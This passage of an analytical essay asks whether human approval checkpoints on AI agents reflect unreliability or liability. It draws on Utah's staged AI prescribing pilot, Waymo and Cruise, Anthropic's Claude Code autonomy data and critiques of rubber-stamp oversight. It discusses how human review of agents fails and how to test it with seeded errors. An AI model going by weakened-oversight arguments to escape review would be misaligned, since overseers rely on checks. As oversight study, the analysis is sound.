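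Reviewing only some payments may be cheaper than reviewing all or none of them. Suppose all the large losses come from the 100 payments a month above $10,000, and the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong in ordinary ways. If reviewers catch every error, checking all payments costs $10,000 a month, while checking none costs $24,000 in expected losses. Checking only the large payments costs $4,300, made up of $500 for reviewers and $3,800 in expected losses from ordinary errors. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something similar. A second model scores the agent's confidence in each answer, and experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

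### Prescriptions approved in stages

Utah used a comparable design for a medical agent. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

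If physicians find no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. This would be good evidence against frequent errors, but 500 patients are too few to rule out an error that harms one in 10,000. Utah addresses rare harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so the worst likely mistake is much less serious than it would be with blood thinners, for example.

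Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to let its AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance for the system, so patients harmed by a renewal could claim against an insured company. This fits the idea that agents get autonomy once somebody has agreed to pay for their mistakes. But Utah also required physicians to review early prescriptions, which suggests that liability was not its only concern.

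In both programmes the company also needed the state's permission, because an AI can't ordinarily prescribe medicine. This legal obstacle is separate from liability, and no such rule prevents a company from letting an agent pay its suppliers.

### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis allow a longer test of whether liability limits autonomy. The company that runs a driverless taxi is the obvious party to sue, and California requires such companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. Google's project, which later became Waymo, began testing self-driving cars in 2009 with a person behind the wheel. It did not open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until October 2020. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco.

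During testing, Google and Waymo would have been responsible for a crash whether or not someone sat behind the wheel. They kept safety drivers mainly because the cars were not yet good enough to drive without them. By the time Waymo removed the drivers, its system had improved a great deal, while who would pay for a crash had changed much less. Changes in the law did matter in California, which did not allow testing on public roads without a driver until 2018.

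Later evidence supports the decision. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. A finance department could hardly collect such evidence about its own agent, because Waymo drives the same kind of trip millions of times and learns about nearly every crash, while overpayments can go unnoticed.

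Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost its freedom to operate even though it was equally clear who was liable and its owner could pay for the harm. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The taxi had responded wrongly to an unusual situation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

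### Whether unreliability is the real obstacle

Anthropic's data give some evidence that people loosen their checkpoints as agents improve and as users see the agents work, which fits the reliability explanation. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Liability probably doesn't explain this difference, because courts and insurers don't change their positions on coding agents as each user gains experience. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

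Both findings have other possible explanations. People who trust agents from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, and some users may take time to turn off Claude Code's default approvals, which they have to do themselves. Interventions also fall when an agent needs less correcting, regardless of users' views on liability. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so these users were giving up less protection than a finance department would.

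Anthropic infers that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which fits the reliability explanation less well. It infers this partly because the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, and grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. If Anthropic is right, something besides the models' ability is holding users back. It could equally be liability, habit or the time it takes to learn when an agent is dependable. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and part of its evidence is METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a success rate at which few companies would leave an agent unsupervised.

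The insurance exclusions of 2026 could be used to test the liability explanation, since policies renew at different times of the year. If liability matters, companies whose new policies exclude AI should have added human approvals, while similar companies still on older policies should not have. A survey could also ask each manager what they would do if the agent made half as many mistakes, and what they would do if the vendor paid for all its mistakes. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Anthropic asked questions like these.

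On present evidence, unreliability explains most checkpoints inside a company better than liability does. Practitioners cite it far more often, and companies keep people involved even when the company alone would bear the loss. When an accounts department pays its own suppliers, it already knows that the company would lose the $1,840. If uncertainty about who bears the loss were the obstacle, paying suppliers would be one of the first jobs companies handed over. Liability probably has more influence over agents that deal with patients, customers or the public, where a lawsuit can cost far more than the original mistake. The two motives also reinforce each other, because the expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error, so an agent that almost never fails needs little supervision even where the damages are high.

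### Approval as a formality

Critics argue that a human checkpoint can be a formality that mainly provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

For example, in March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor safety practices and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received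 three years' probation.

Civil liability is harder to shift to an employee. If an accounts clerk approves the $18,400 payment, the company still bears the loss, and the clerk faces only blame within the company and possibly dismissal.

Whether the clerk could have prevented the mistake depends on time and information. At a wage of $60 an hour, five minutes of review costs $5 and is enough to compare the payment with the warehouse's return slip. A company that allows one minute pays only $1, but the clerk will probably look at the agent's summary, see that the payment matches the amount the agent calculated, and approve it. If such a clerk catches 10% of the errors, review saves an average of $40 for each error the agent makes, so it is worth $1 per payment only if the agent gets more than 2.5% of payments wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the company spends $1 per payment on review and saves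 an average of 40 cents.

Agents put this kind of pressure on reviewers because they produce work faster than people can read it. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes how her team learned from an enormous set of changes to one of its agents that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Neither that figure nor the 73% of tool calls in which Anthropic detected a person shows how closely people checked the work. Anthropic also found less human involvement in the most complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%), although complex work presumably gives a reviewer more to catch.

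Approving every action may not be the best form of oversight. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they were watching and stepping in when it mattered. That is plausible for a programmer with the work on screen, but watching would not stop a payment that goes out in seconds.

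Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies can also give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting a system, that human oversight of it would work.

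A company can cheaply test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A finance department could similarly add 50 invoices with known errors to a month's queue, with payment blocked. If the reviewers catch 45, the review is working. If they catch five, the company can give them more time and direct access to the warehouse records, or it can drop the review. A company that keeps the review unchanged after that result probably wants the reviewers' signatures for another purpose, such as showing a court that it took care.
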